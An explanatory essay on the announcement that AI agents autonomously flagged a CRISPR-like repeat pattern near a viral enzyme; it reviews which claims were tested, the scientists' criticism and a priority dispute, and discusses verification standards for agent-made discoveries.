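*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input on a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, with a second agent reviewing each task. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes and sent 19 reports to people. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

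The claims in the announcement had very different amounts of support:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA contains the repeats | Count them in the sequence | The agent did this |
| Nobody had described the pattern | Search the literature | The agent did this, but a search can't find unpublished work |
| The virus makes short RNAs from the repeats | Laboratory tests and published data on infected bacteria | Scientists confirmed it |
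| The enzyme is active | Laboratory tests | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme works on these RNAs | Laboratory tests | Not yet shown |

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports the biologist Lucas Harrington's view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

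Others saw more value in the result. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. The MIT Technology Review article also accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying is legitimate scientific work. The preprint behind the announcement, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, argues that ordinary search software finds only features that researchers specify in advance. The agent noticed one that nobody had specified. This is some evidence against the worry that agents ignore anomalies, although it doesn't show how many others they missed.

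Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern, and wondered whether Anthropic had learned of it from his conversations with Claude. Anthropic denied this. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre's earlier description was in unpublished doctoral work. If so, the agent could have searched the literature perfectly and still wrongly concluded that the pattern was new.

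A rule of always verifying would have required Anthropic to establish what the system does before announcing it, which could take years. Researchers published the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they help defend bacteria against viruses until 2007. Publishing an unexplained pattern lets other laboratories investigate it. The same history also supports Harrington, because the repeats became important to medicine only after scientists had worked out what they do.

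If the requirements depended on the type of claim, the agents could report the repeats after counting them, but any claim about what the enzyme does would need a laboratory test. The preprint largely meets this standard, because it discloses that the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. But the phrase "enzyme system" in the announcement's headline may lead readers to assume that the parts work together, so the rules would have to cover headlines as well as papers.

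If agents had to earn permission to skip verification steps, these agents could not have skipped any yet, because this was the laboratory's first result. Scientists could start a record of the agents' accuracy by checking all 19 reports. If the agents went on to identify hundreds of patterns correctly, that would justify relying on them to identify more, but the laboratory would still need to test what each pattern does.
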